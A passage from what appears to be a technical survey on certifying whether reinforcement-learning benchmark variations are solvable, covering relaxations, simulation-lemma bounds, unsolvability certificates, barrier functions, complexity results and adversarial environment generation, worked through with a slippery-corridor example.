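### Changes that only look easier

A change that removes a difficulty can still make the task harder, or even unsolvable. Suppose a robot on ice slides in whichever direction it pushes off until something stops it. It starts at the left end of a row of six cells and has to come to rest on the fourth. If there is a block on the fifth cell, a single push to the right is enough. Without the block, the robot slides to the sixth cell, and from there it can only slide back to the first, so it can never stop on the fourth.

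Lower friction can make a task easier or harder. It makes a heavy box easier to push, but a walking robot needs friction to push itself forward and to stop. Removing an object can make movement easier but observations less useful, if the agent uses that object as a landmark to find its way.

In Highway, removing a car is a relaxation because the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes, so the agent can take the same actions as before without meeting any new danger. In a simulator where drivers react to one another, removing a slow car might let a faster one behind it catch up with the agent. The relaxations in the other two games are less certain. A smoother surface is probably easier for a walker, but Eniser and colleagues treat this as common sense and don't prove it.

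Newer testing tools also leave this judgement to the user. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool that lets testers change an environment whenever it resets or takes a step. They used the method from π-fuzz on Cart Pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and made the task easier by reducing the pole's starting angle. They found more than 100 cases in which the agent handled the larger angle but failed at the smaller one.

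However, a smaller angle can make the task harder. Suppose the pole leans to the left and is swinging to the right just fast enough to come to rest upright. If the tester sets the angle to zero but keeps the speed, the pole swings past upright and starts to fall to the right, so the cart has more to correct. For small tilts and speeds, a good controller can almost certainly balance the pole in both cases, so the agent's failure is a bug anyway. But close to the limit of what the cart can correct, the smaller angle alone doesn't prove that the failure was avoidable.

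Many metamorphic tests don't involve relaxations. Gross and colleagues give the example of doubling gravity and checking whether a spacecraft uses more thrust. An agent that doesn't is behaving suspiciously, but this doesn't establish that a safe landing was possible. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) compared tests of this wider kind with ordinary checks of task success. Each found many problems that the other missed, and the metamorphic tests were particularly good at revealing poor-quality movements. However, violating a metamorphic relation is evidence of an avoidable failure only if the relation is a relaxation.

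Proving that a change is a relaxation requires a rule that turns any successful policy for the original task into one for the changed task. In Highway, the rule is to drive as if the missing car were still there. If there is no such rule, it may be simpler to run the old witness in the new variation and check whether it still reaches λ.

### Variations that are nearly the same

If a harder variation can be solved, so can any easier variation that is a relaxation of it. To infer from an easier variation that a harder one can be solved, we can use the fact that a small change in the environment can have only a limited effect in a limited time.

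Suppose variations θ and θ′ have the same starting state, observations and criterion for success, but slightly different dynamics. For a given current state, action and set of possible next states, the probability of landing in that set may differ between θ and θ′. Let δ be the largest such difference over all states, actions and sets. In the corridor, an attempted move succeeds with probability 1 − p in one variation and 1 − p′ in the other, so δ = |p − p′|.

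Now run the same policy in both variations side by side:

1. As long as both runs have had the same history, the policy chooses the same action in both.
2. We can then draw the two next states together in such a way that they differ with probability at most δ.
3. Over H steps, the probability that the runs ever differ is at most δ added up H times, or Hδ.
4. If the runs never differ, both succeed or both fail.

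The two success probabilities can therefore differ by at most Hδ:

|J(π, θ) − J(π, θ′)| ≤ Hδ

This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It holds for every policy, including those with memory. If a witness scores J(π, θ) in one variation, it scores at least J(π, θ) − Hδ in the other. The other variation is therefore solvable if this lower bound is at least λ. Since the same policy works throughout the range, all the variations in it are jointly solvable. A relaxation doesn't guarantee this, because each variation may need a different policy.

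The guarantee is weak, though. The best corridor policy scores 0.998 over 10 steps at p = 0.1, so it is guaranteed to score at least 0.998 − 10(p − 0.1) at a higher p. This bound falls below 0.8 at about p = 0.12, but the corridor is solvable up to about p = 0.327.

Adding up δ overstates the risk, because two runs can differ for the first time only once. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a share 1 − δ of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − δ)ᴴ is left after H steps. The most that a policy can lose is then 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ, which is never more than Hδ. For the corridor, this raises the guaranteed limit only from 0.120 to 0.122:

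| Slip probability | Score guaranteed by Hδ | Score guaranteed by overlap | Best achievable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.996 |
| 0.15 | 0.498 | 0.597 | 0.990 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.347 | 0.967 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.106 | 0.850 |

Both bounds are loose here because they count any difference between the runs as a failure. The corridor robot can slip four times and still arrive in time, so an extra slip usually doesn't make it late.

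In other tasks, a single difference is enough to cause failure. If the robot had to make 10 successful moves in 10 steps, it would always succeed at p = 0 and succeed with probability (1 − δ)¹⁰ at p = δ, which is exactly what the overlap bound guarantees. Lobel and Parr prove that no better bound is possible from δ and the episode length alone, using a similar example in which a process can leave a rewarding state and never return. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that a tighter analysis of the gap between two simulators won't help. A better guarantee has to use something about the task, such as the number of slips the robot can make and still succeed.

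The bounds are even less useful for long episodes. Suppose a walker can earn up to 1 point per step for 1,000 steps, and δ is 0.01. The finite-horizon formula from Lobel and Parr allows a loss of up to 900 points, so a policy that earns all 1,000 points in one variation is guaranteed only 100 in the other. The older version of the lemma allows a loss of almost 5,000 points, which is more than the walker can earn.

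In a physics simulator without random events, δ is uninformative. A slightly heavier torso always moves to a slightly different position, so the two variations never produce the same next state and δ is 1, however small the change in weight. A useful bound has to account for how far apart the two positions are and how quickly the gap can grow. Lobel and Parr mention 2018 work of this kind by Asadi and colleagues, which assumes that nearby states lead to nearby next states. This is a strong assumption for a walking robot, because a tiny difference in height can determine whether a foot touches the ground.

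Closeness is most useful for extending a result that other methods have already established. In the corridor, a witness at p = 0.3 shows, by relaxation, that every lower slip probability is also solvable. Its score of 0.850 is 0.05 above the threshold, so the Hδ bound extends the result up to p = 0.305.

### Solving a group of variations at once

If a complete model of the dynamics is available, a computer can check whole groups of similar variations without relying on such loose bounds. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka et al., 2024) describes a delivery robot that must have at least a 99% chance of crossing a slippery room successfully. Each position of a chair in the room gives a different variation. If the chair is on the right, the robot can go along the left wall, and the same policy works for many chair positions. If the chair is near the entrance, no policy is safe enough.

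Their algorithm treats a group of variations as a game against an opponent. The agent chooses an action, and the opponent chooses which variation in the group determines the result. The opponent may switch to another variation in the next state, which makes the game at least as hard as any single variation. If the agent can still reach λ, the algorithm has found one policy that succeeds in every variation in the group. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the algorithm splits the group and tries again.

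In the corridor, the opponent would always choose the highest slip probability. The agent can still score 0.850 for the group from 0.1 to 0.3, so one calculation proves that the whole group is solvable at λ = 0.8. For the group from 0.1 to 0.4, it can score only 0.633, so the algorithm would have to split the group.

On one set of test problems, Andriushchenko and colleagues found 246 policies that together cover 94 million variations. This took less than 30 minutes, whereas solving the variations one at a time covered 3.7% of them in 24 hours. The method needs exact transition probabilities for a finite set of states, so it works for grid worlds and similar models but not directly for a simulated humanoid.

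### Building a variation around a known solution

A designer can also start with a solution and create a task that it solves. *Toward Agile Maneuvers in Highly Constrained Spaces* (2020) does this to train robots to drive through narrow gaps. The method takes a path the robot can follow and adds imaginary obstacles around it until no other route is possible. *Extended Abstract* (2020), a short paper on the same approach, calls this the "dual" of motion planning because it looks for obstacles that make a given path the best one, rather than the best path through given obstacles. The robot can therefore collect its paths by driving at random in a safe, empty space.

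*Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2025) extends the idea to moving obstacles. To simplify the problem, it first places each obstacle only at the moment when it restricts the robot most. The original path is then close to optimal, though not necessarily optimal. This doesn't matter for a benchmark, because a variation is solvable as long as the known path still reaches λ.

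These papers generate training data, but a benchmark could use the same construction. The original 2020 method assumes that every command has a fixed effect. If the robot's movements are noisy, the designer must leave enough space around the path and check over many runs that the robot still succeeds often enough. The agent must also be able to find the path with its own sensors.

Benchmark designers can also choose only perturbations that preserve an existing solution. Swapping a robot's left and right commands, for example, leaves the best achievable score unchanged, because the agent can swap them back. A single policy may still be unable to solve both the normal and the swapped version.

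Most level generators offer weaker assurances. The generators in Procgen, a benchmark of environments with automatically generated levels, are designed to make every level solvable but don't guarantee it. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that more than 99% of the levels in each environment are believed to be solvable. That is good enough for an average score, but a single unsolvable level could ruin a worst-case score. If 1% of levels were unsolvable, a random sample of 200 would have an 87% chance of containing at least one.

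Guaranteeing solvability limits what the benchmark can test. If new obstacles never block the route that worked in the unperturbed environment, an agent can pass by repeating a memorised route, so the test can't show whether it can find a detour. Building each variation around a different path avoids this problem, but the tasks still depend on how the designer found the paths. Random driving rarely produces a manoeuvre that requires planning many steps ahead, so tasks based on it will rarely require one.

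A benchmark built only in this way also contains no impossible tasks, so it can't test whether a delivery robot recognises that every route is blocked and stops safely instead of trying to force its way through. To test that, the designer needs variations in which no policy can reach the goal, and must prove that none can.

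## Proving that no policy can succeed

To prove that a variation is unsolvable, we need an upper bound on V*(θ), a number that no permitted policy's score can exceed. If the bound is below λ, the variation is unsolvable. If it isn't, the question stays open, because V*(θ) may be much lower than the bound.

In the corridor, each attempt to move succeeds with probability 1 − p, and the robot has at most 10 attempts. Whatever its policy, it therefore makes at most 10(1 − p) successful moves on average. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a non-negative quantity reaches 6 is at most its average divided by 6, so:

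V*(p) ≤ 10(1 − p) / 6

At p = 0.7 the robot averages at most 3 successful moves, so its chance of making 6 is at most 0.5. This proves that the corridor is unsolvable at λ = 0.8, although the bound is far above the true value of 0.047. At p = 0.4 the corridor is still unsolvable, but the bound is 1 and so cannot prove it. The inequality proves unsolvability only for p above 0.52, although the corridor becomes unsolvable at about 0.327.

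An upper bound on the score, which Steinmetz and colleagues call an optimistic bound, can be useful even if it doesn't settle solvability. It limits how much of a shortfall can be due to the agent. If an agent scores 0.60 and no policy can exceed 0.633, the agent's regret is at most 0.033.

### Exhaustive search and dynamic programming

In a deterministic environment, a breadth-first search that finishes without finding the goal proves the task impossible. If the search runs out of time, as AIProbe's often did, we still don't know whether the task can be solved. If episodes have a fixed number of steps, the search only has to go that many steps deep.

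Such a search is feasible when many action sequences lead to the same states. With four actions and 100 steps there are about 10⁶⁰ sequences, but the largest grid in AIProbe's Lava domain has only 10,000 states, and the search needs to expand each state only once.

If outcomes are random, dynamic programming computes V* by working backwards from the end. In the corridor, let V(m, k) be the best success probability with m moves still to make and k steps left:

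V(m, k) = max{ V(m, k − 1), (1 − p) · V(m − 1, k − 1) + p · V(m, k − 1) }

The first option is to wait and the second is to try to move. Given V(0, k) = 1 and V(m, 0) = 0 for m above 0, a computer can immediately calculate all 77 values. At p = 0.4, V(6, 10) = 0.633, which proves what we could not prove with Markov's inequality.

This requires exact transition probabilities and a manageable number of states. The state of HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, consists of 18 positions and velocities, so even ten possible values for each would give 10¹⁸ combinations. Rounding the state to such a grid also changes the dynamics, so the result is a valid bound on the original task only if someone also bounds the rounding error.

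### The Bellman inequality and linear programmes

An upper bound doesn't require the exact value of every state. Suppose we assign a number W(s, t) to every state s and step t such that W(s, T + 1) ≥ 0 and, for every state, action and step:

W(s, t) ≥ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · W(s′, t + 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the Bellman inequality, and any W that satisfies it gives an upper bound on V*:

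1. Run any policy. Whatever action it takes at step t, the reward plus the W of the next state is on average at most the W of the current state.
2. Add these inequalities over all T steps. The intermediate values of W cancel, so the expected return plus the expected final W is at most W(s₁, 1).
3. The final W is never negative, so the expected return alone is at most W(s₁, 1).

The first step holds even if the policy remembers the whole history, so V*(θ) ≤ W(s₁, 1).

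Markov's bound for the corridor is an example. With n successful moves made and k steps left, let W = (n + (1 − p)k) / 6. An attempted move raises n by 1 − p on average and lowers k by 1, so the average W stays the same. Waiting lowers W. At the end, W is 1 if the robot has made all 6 moves and at least 0 otherwise, so it is never less than the reward.

Other choices of W can give tighter bounds. For any z of at least 1, the function zⁿ⁻⁶ · (p + (1 − p)z)ᵏ also satisfies the inequality. The table shows the bound for the best z:

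| Slip probability p | Best achievable score | Linear W | Exponential W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.633 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.377 | 0.833 | 0.818 |
| 0.6 | 0.166 | 0.667 | 0.444 |
| 0.7 | 0.047 | 0.500 | 0.147 |

At λ = 0.8, neither function proves that no policy can succeed when the slip probability p is 0.4 or 0.5, but both do at 0.6 and 0.7. A proof at one slip probability also holds at all higher ones, since more slipping only makes the task harder.

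For a finite task, finding the W with the lowest W(s₁, 1) is a linear programme, because every constraint is linear in the unknown values of W. The minimum equals V*(θ). The programme has a companion problem, called its dual, whose unknowns are how often to take each action in each state, so solving it amounts to choosing a policy. A policy gives a lower bound on V*, a W gives an upper bound, and the two bounds are equal at the optimum.

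For larger tasks, researchers can restrict W to a simple form, such as a weighted sum of a few state features. The bound may be looser, but it remains valid as long as W satisfies the inequality for every state and action. Checking a random sample of states isn't enough, because W could violate the inequality at a state outside the sample.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle to produce proofs that a separate program can check. To put an upper bound on the probability of reaching a goal without a time limit, the certificate gives each state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1. This number must be 1 at the goal. In every other state, it must be at least as high as the average x of the next state under any action. If these conditions hold, no policy reaches the goal from s with probability above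 x(s).

The opposite inequality isn't enough to prove that a policy can succeed. If x = 1 in every state, each value is consistent with the values of its successors, even if the goal is unreachable. A certificate of solvability therefore also has to show that the policy makes progress towards the goal. This problem doesn't arise with a fixed time limit, because every step reduces the number remaining.

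Two algorithms certified upper and lower bounds for 396 of 447 test problems. They usually took less than a minute on problems with up to 100,000 states and usually ran out of time above 10 million. The method also works for a benchmark with a time limit if each state includes the number of steps remaining, but a task with 100,000 states and a 100-step limit then has 10 million states.

### Unsolvability certificates in planning

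For deterministic tasks with a complete written description, planning researchers have developed certificates that don't list every state. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2017), in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning*, base theirs on a set of states that:

- contains the starting state;
- contains no goal state;
- has no action leading out of it.

An agent that starts in such a set can never reach the goal. Without a block, the earlier robot on ice can only slide between the first and sixth cells, and those two cells meet all three conditions. In every unsolvable task, the states reachable from the start form such a set.

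To find a set without exploring all those states, planners solve an easier version of the task. One common version, the delete relaxation, lets facts become true but never false again, so a robot that has picked up a key keeps it even after using it up. If the only key to a room is locked inside that room, the goal is unreachable even in this version, so the original task is unsolvable. But the relaxation doesn't detect every unsolvable task. If a robot with only one key must open two doors that each use up a key, the easier version has a solution even though the original has none.

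Eriksson, Röger and Helmert tested their method on 702 unsolvable tasks. Their best planner, which simplifies a task by grouping states together, recognised 223 of them as unsolvable within 30 minutes each. It produced certificates for 191, and a separate program verified 155 of these, or 22% of all the tasks. An undecided task in a benchmark may therefore well be unsolvable. To discourage guessing, a 2016 planning competition disqualified a planner from a whole problem domain if it wrongly reported a task as unsolvable.

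In a later paper, *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, the same researchers replace the single set with a proof built from small, checkable statements, which they argue is more flexible.

These certificates prove that the goal can never be reached, but most benchmarks only need proof that it can't be reached within the episode. A goal 300 steps away is out of reach in a 100-step episode, but no set of the kind described above can show this. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) introduces certificates that no plan costs less than B. If each action costs 1 and B is T + 1, such a certificate proves that no plan reaches the goal within T steps.

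The proof uses a statement about the state and the cost so far. The statement must be true at the start, stay true after every action, and be false in any goal state reached at a cost below B. In a corridor without slips, one such statement is "the robot has made no more moves than it has used steps", which proves that 6 moves take at least 6 steps. Dold and colleagues show that for A*, a standard search algorithm, writing down the proof increases the running time by only a constant factor, provided that writing down proofs for the estimates that guide the search also adds only a constant factor.

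If outcomes are random, planners can still use these methods by letting the agent choose each outcome. A goal that is unreachable even then has V* = 0. In the corridor, a robot that could choose never to slip would always succeed, so for every slip probability below 1, this relaxation leaves open whether the task can be solved.

### Letting the agent see the future

*Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) describes a relaxation that works better with random events. It gives the agent information earlier than it would normally be available, such as the results of all future random draws. The agent can ignore this information, so its best score is at least V*. In the simplest form, a computer draws all the random events of an episode, finds the best action sequence for those events, and repeats this many times. The average of the resulting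 scores estimates an upper bound on V*.

Foresight doesn't help the corridor robot, because trying to move at every step is already best. The upper bound therefore equals V*, which is 0.633 at p = 0.4. Suppose 633 of 1,000 sets of random draws allow six successful moves. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 0.039, so V* is at most 0.672 with 95% confidence. This proves, at the same confidence level, that the corridor is unsolvable at λ = 0.8.

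Where foresight is valuable, the bound is weak. In the coin-toss task, for example, it is 1 although V* is 0.5. Brown and colleagues tighten such bounds by subtracting a penalty z from the reward. The penalty must be at most 0 on average for every policy that doesn't use the extra information. For any such policy π:

E[r(π)] ≤ E[r(π) − z(π)] ≤ the best penalised score with the extra information

The first inequality holds because the average penalty is at most 0. The second holds because the informed agent could follow π too.

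In the coin example, let the penalty z be ½ for a correct call and −½ for a wrong one. A policy without foresight is right half the time, so its average penalty is 0. The reward minus the penalty is ½ whichever side the agent calls, so foresight doesn't help and the bound is exactly ½.

For longer tasks, a good penalty comes from an estimate of each state's value. At each step, the penalty reduces the agent's reward by the estimated value of the state it reaches minus the average estimated value of the states it could have reached. The bound is valid even if the estimate is poor or violates the Bellman inequality, and it equals V* if the estimate is perfect.

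The difficult part is finding the best action sequence for each set of random draws. If a planner misses it, the average can fall below V*, which would make the proof invalid. For a robot arm, this means solving a long motion-planning problem optimally, or at least bounding its optimal value from above, thousands of times. Brown and colleagues applied the method to inventory control and option pricing, where these problems are much simpler. *Duality and DeepMartingale for High-Dimensional Optimal Switching* (2026) derives computable upper bounds for a harder case, in which a decision maker switches between operating regimes. The simplest bound it considers can't be computed, because the bound for each regime depends on the unknown values of the others.

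### Limits set by the agent's sensors

All the bounds so far also hold for agents with poor sensors, since seeing less can't raise the best achievable score. But the bounds may be too high for such agents. At the fork with the unreliable lamp, for example, a bound based on the full state can't be below 1.

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive a bound from the amount of information that the sensors provide. For a single decision with a reward between 0 and 1, it needs two numbers. One is q, the best score possible without looking at the sensors. The other is I, the mutual information between the sensor reading and the state, which measures how much the reading reveals. The best achievable score is at most the largest p that satisfies:

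p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

At the fork, q is 0.5 because the goal is equally likely to be on either side. One look at a lamp that is wrong 30% of the time gives I = 0.082. The bound on p is then 0.7, which is also the best achievable score. After three looks the bound is 0.813, but the best policy scores only 0.784. The three-look task is therefore unsolvable at λ = 0.8, but the bound can't prove this because it is above 0.8.

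Majumdar and colleagues also applied the bound to a simulated robot that chooses one of ten paths past six randomly placed obstacles. When the robot's depth sensor measures distance along 5 rays, the bound shows with 95% confidence that no policy can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. With 50 rays, a neural network avoided collisions about 86% of the time. At λ = 0.8, the task is therefore solvable with 50 rays but not with 5.

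The method computes the bound from sampled obstacle layouts and sensor readings, so it doesn't need equations for the obstacles' distribution. It does need a formula for the probability of each sensor reading and a finite set of actions. For longer tasks, it goes through every action sequence. With ten actions, there are 100,000 sequences over 5 steps and 10¹⁰⁰ over 100 steps.

Bounds on agents with limited information can also show that a set of variations is not jointly solvable. Suppose the environment picks a variation at random without revealing it to the agent. A policy's worst score over the set is at most its average score, so an upper bound on the best average is also an upper bound on the best worst-case score. In the earlier example of two closed doors and one attempt, no policy averages more than 0.5 over the two variations, so no policy has a worst-case score above 0.5.

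### Reachability and barriers for continuous motion

For a robot that moves continuously, reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the robot could reach in the time available. If the set contains no goal state, the variation is unsolvable. The simplest version uses a speed limit. A robot that can't go faster than 2 metres per second travels at most 20 metres in 10 seconds, so it can't reach a goal 25 metres away in that time.

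More precise methods also track acceleration, obstacles and the robot's joints. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does this with a form of dynamic programming on a grid of states, so, as with other grid methods, the grid grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. Methods that enclose the reachable states in simple shapes such as boxes can handle more dimensions, but the shapes also contain unreachable states. This excess tends to grow with every step, and the shapes may eventually include the goal even if no policy can reach it.

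A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that separates where the system can go from where it can't, without computing the reachable set. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) gives a standard definition for keeping a system safe, in which B is at most 0 at the start and above 0 in every unsafe state. From any state where B is at most 0, some action must keep B at most 0. Such a function proves that a safe controller exists.

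To prove that a goal is unreachable, we replace the unsafe states in this definition with goal states and require every action, not just one, to keep B at or below 0.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall 40 metres away. It can brake but not steer, and its goal is to stop before the wall. Let b be its maximum deceleration, d its distance from the wall and v its speed, and let:

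B = 2bd − v²

If the car has stopped before the wall, v = 0 and d is positive, so B is positive. If it brakes with deceleration a, B changes at a rate of 2v(a − b). Since a can't exceed b, B never rises. On an icy road with b = 2, B starts at 160 − 400 = −240, so the car can't stop in time. On a dry road with b = 8, B starts at 640 − 400 = 240, so the proof doesn't apply, and the car can stop within 25 metres.

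Finding such a function for a complex robot is much harder. The usual methods search among polynomials, but the equations for a robot's joints contain sines and cosines. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) addresses this by rewriting the equations as polynomials with extra variables and constraints. Like most work in this field, it is meant to show that a robot can stay safe, so using it to prove that no policy can succeed would require the stricter condition on all actions. Walking and grasping add another difficulty because the forces change abruptly when a foot or finger makes contact.

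Failing to find a barrier is inconclusive. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes this point about safety proofs, where a system may be safe even if no one has found a certificate for it.

Random disturbances often make every state reachable with some tiny probability, so a barrier can no longer separate reachable states from unreachable ones. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) instead tracks the average value of barrier functions over time and derives a probability from it. The bounds from the Bellman inequality work similarly.

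### Learned models and black-box simulators

Researchers often don't have equations for an environment, only a program they can run or a model learned from data. Many certificates for such systems apply to a single policy. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024), for example, defines its certificates for a system under a given policy. Even if such a certificate proved that the given policy never reached the goal, a different policy might still reach it.

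*Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) deals with properties over a fixed number of steps, such as staying out of an unsafe region until step T. This suits benchmarks with a time limit, where treating the goal as the unsafe region could show that it isn't reached in time. But data recorded under one controller contain only that controller's actions. A proof about all policies also needs data on the other actions, or an assumption about their effects.

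One approach is to estimate the dynamics and allow for the error. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) constructs sets of transition probabilities consistent with the data and computes the best score possible under any probabilities in those sets. Under the paper's assumptions, this score is an upper bound on V* whenever the sets contain the true probabilities. With little data, the sets are so large that the bound may be no lower than the maximum possible return.

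Suppose we can run the corridor simulator but don't know p. We make 1,000 attempts to move and 300 succeed. With 95% confidence, the true success probability per attempt is at most 0.339. Even at 0.339, the best policy would complete the corridor only about 8% of the time, so the variation is unsolvable at λ = 0.8. This conclusion depends on the slip probability being the same everywhere. If the floor were dry in a part we never sampled, the bound could be wrong.

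A bound computed in a learned model can be corrected with the Hδ bound from the simulation lemma, where δ now measures the gap between the model and the real environment. A bound of 0.633 in a ten-step model proves that the environment is unsolvable at λ = 0.8 if δ is at most 0.016. Over 1,000 steps, δ would have to be at most 0.00016 for the same proof to hold.

### What the complexity results imply

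Complexity theory explains why no method works well on every task. Its results depend on how the task is described and how long the agent has:

| Problem | Main assumptions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does a classical planning task have a plan? | Deterministic actions, known start, states described by true-or-false facts, no limit on plan length | PSPACE-complete |
| Does it have a plan of at most T steps? | As above, with T at most polynomial in the size of the description | NP-complete |
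| Can a policy reach λ in a finite MDP within T steps? | Fully observed, all states and probabilities listed, T at most polynomial in the size of the list | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Can a policy reach λ in a finite POMDP within T steps? | All states and probabilities listed, T no larger than the number of states, policies with memory | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a policy reach a given value in a POMDP with an infinite horizon? | Only probabilistic information about the state, discounted or undiscounted total reward | Undecidable |

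PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Bylander proved in 1994 that classical planning is PSPACE-complete, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the same for finite-horizon POMDPs in 1987. Classical planning is hard because a short description can define a huge number of states. A task with 100 true-or-false facts can have 2¹⁰⁰ states. If the description listed every state, breadth-first search would solve the task in time polynomial in the length of the list.

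The NP-completeness result explains why solvability is easier to prove than unsolvability. If a short plan exists, anyone can verify it by carrying it out. But unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt, some tasks without a plan have no short proof that no plan exists.

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) shows that comparing the best score with a threshold is undecidable in the infinite-horizon case. This means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every such problem, however long it runs. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) notes that whether a policy can reach the goal at all is decidable for POMDPs, although the quantum version of this question is undecidable.

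Undecidability matters less when rewards are discounted. If γ = 0.99 and each reward is between 0 and 1, everything after the first 1,000 steps adds less than 0.005 to the return. An algorithm can therefore approximate V* as closely as needed, and it will eventually decide whether V* reaches λ unless the two are exactly equal.

The undecidability results don't apply to a benchmark with a fixed horizon and finitely many states, actions and observations. An algorithm can find the best policy by going through every sequence of actions and observations. With two actions and two observations, there are about a million sequences over 10 steps, which a computer can handle, but about 10⁶⁰ over 100 steps, which is too many to go through.

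The hardness results describe the worst case as tasks grow, so they don't imply that any particular variation is hard to decide. If a wall blocks a robot's only route, the proof that the task is unsolvable may take one line, even in a simulator with billions of states.

### From equations to the running simulator

A benchmark measures scores in a running program, but many proofs concern the equations that the program approximates, and the two can give different results. In the equations for the car on ice, a car travelling at 20 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared needs 100 metres to stop. If the wall is 99.8 metres away, B is negative at the start, which proves that the car can't stop in time under those equations.

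But a simulator moves the car in small time steps. If each step lasts 0.05 seconds and the program lowers the speed before using it to update the position, as many physics simulators do, the simulated car stops after 99.5 metres, just before the wall. The variation is therefore solvable in the benchmark, even though the proof about the equations is correct.

Simulators can also allow moves that their designers never intended. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves a metre in each step of 0.05 seconds. If the program checks for collisions only at the end of each step, the car can pass through a wall half a metre thick. Learning algorithms sometimes find such faults. As with other shortcuts, a policy that reaches λ this way makes the variation solvable.

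Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, and even a tiny error can violate an inequality. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues found that ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates. They reduced the problem by always rounding in the safe direction and changing the values more gradually, then checked the finished certificates with exact fractions. They also verified their checker with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But they did not verify the software that turns a task description into a list of states and probabilities, so a mistake there can result in a correct proof about the wrong task.

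Several methods can narrow the gap between the equations and the benchmark's code. For a small deterministic environment, an exhaustive search can run the code itself. For a larger one, a proof can use the program's update rule instead of the original equations and bound the rounding errors. If a proof about the equations leaves a large enough margin, it also holds despite small differences between the equations and the code. The car that starts 40 metres from the wall needs about 100 metres to stop, so an error of half a metre would not change the conclusion.

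Researchers can also test a claimed proof by training specialist policies on the variation. If one of them reliably reaches λ, either the proof contains a mistake or it describes a different environment from the one the benchmark runs.

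## Estimating solvability while training environments are generated

Some training methods choose the environments that the agent trains on, so they have to estimate solvability thousands of times in a single run. In the simplest of these methods, an adversary sets the environment's parameters and earns reward when the agent does badly, which is meant to prepare the agent for the worst case. But if the adversary can make the task impossible, doing so is its best choice. In the corridor, it would set the slip probability to 1, so no move would ever succeed, every policy would score 0, and the agent would learn nothing.

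Dennis and colleagues saw this happen in two tasks. In mazes, the adversary learned to put the goal where the agent couldn't reach it. In the other task, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and its maximum strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own over 300 rounds of training. At full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training.

To prevent this, a training method needs some estimate of V*(θ) for every candidate environment. These estimates must take little compute, so they might also seem a good way to check a benchmark.

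### A penalty for infeasible choices

Lanier and colleagues keep the adversary but penalise it for choosing variations that aren't λ-feasible. Their method, FARR (feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning), replaces the agent's score with:

U(π, θ) = J(π, θ) if V*(θ) ≥ λ, and C otherwise

The adversary tries to minimize U, so a large C discourages it from choosing infeasible variations. If C is higher than any score the agent can reach, every feasible variation is better for the adversary than every infeasible one, whatever the agent does. Lanier and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of this game (a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone) is also an equilibrium of the game restricted to feasible variations. Nobody has to list the feasible variations in advance, but at least one must exist.

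Their example with the three cabinets shows the effect. The agent doesn't know where the bowl is and chooses whether to look for it. A failed attempt costs points. In this table, C is 500, as in the paper, and the other numbers are illustrative:

| Agent's choice | Left cabinet | Middle cabinet | Locked cabinet, no penalty | Locked cabinet, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the bowl | 2 | 1 | −1 | 500 |
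| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Without the penalty, the adversary can always defeat an attempt by putting the bowl in the locked cabinet, so the agent learns to do nothing. The penalty makes the middle cabinet the adversary's best choice, so the agent learns to look for the bowl, which is the right behaviour if the real bowl is never locked away.

To solve larger games, Lanier and colleagues use a variant of Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), an algorithm that builds up a population of policies for the agent and a population of variations for the adversary. Each round works as follows:

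1. Solve the small game between the current populations. The solution gives each side a mixture, which is a probability for each member of its population.
2. Train a new policy against the adversary's mixture and add it to the agent's population.
3. Add three randomly chosen variations to the adversary's population. For each one, train a specialist policy to estimate V*(θ) and decide whether the penalty applies.
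4. Run the new pairs of policies and variations to find their scores.

The new variations are random, so the adversary doesn't actively search for difficult ones. The paper lists this as a limitation, and it matters more as the number of parameters grows.

### Lava World and the three robots

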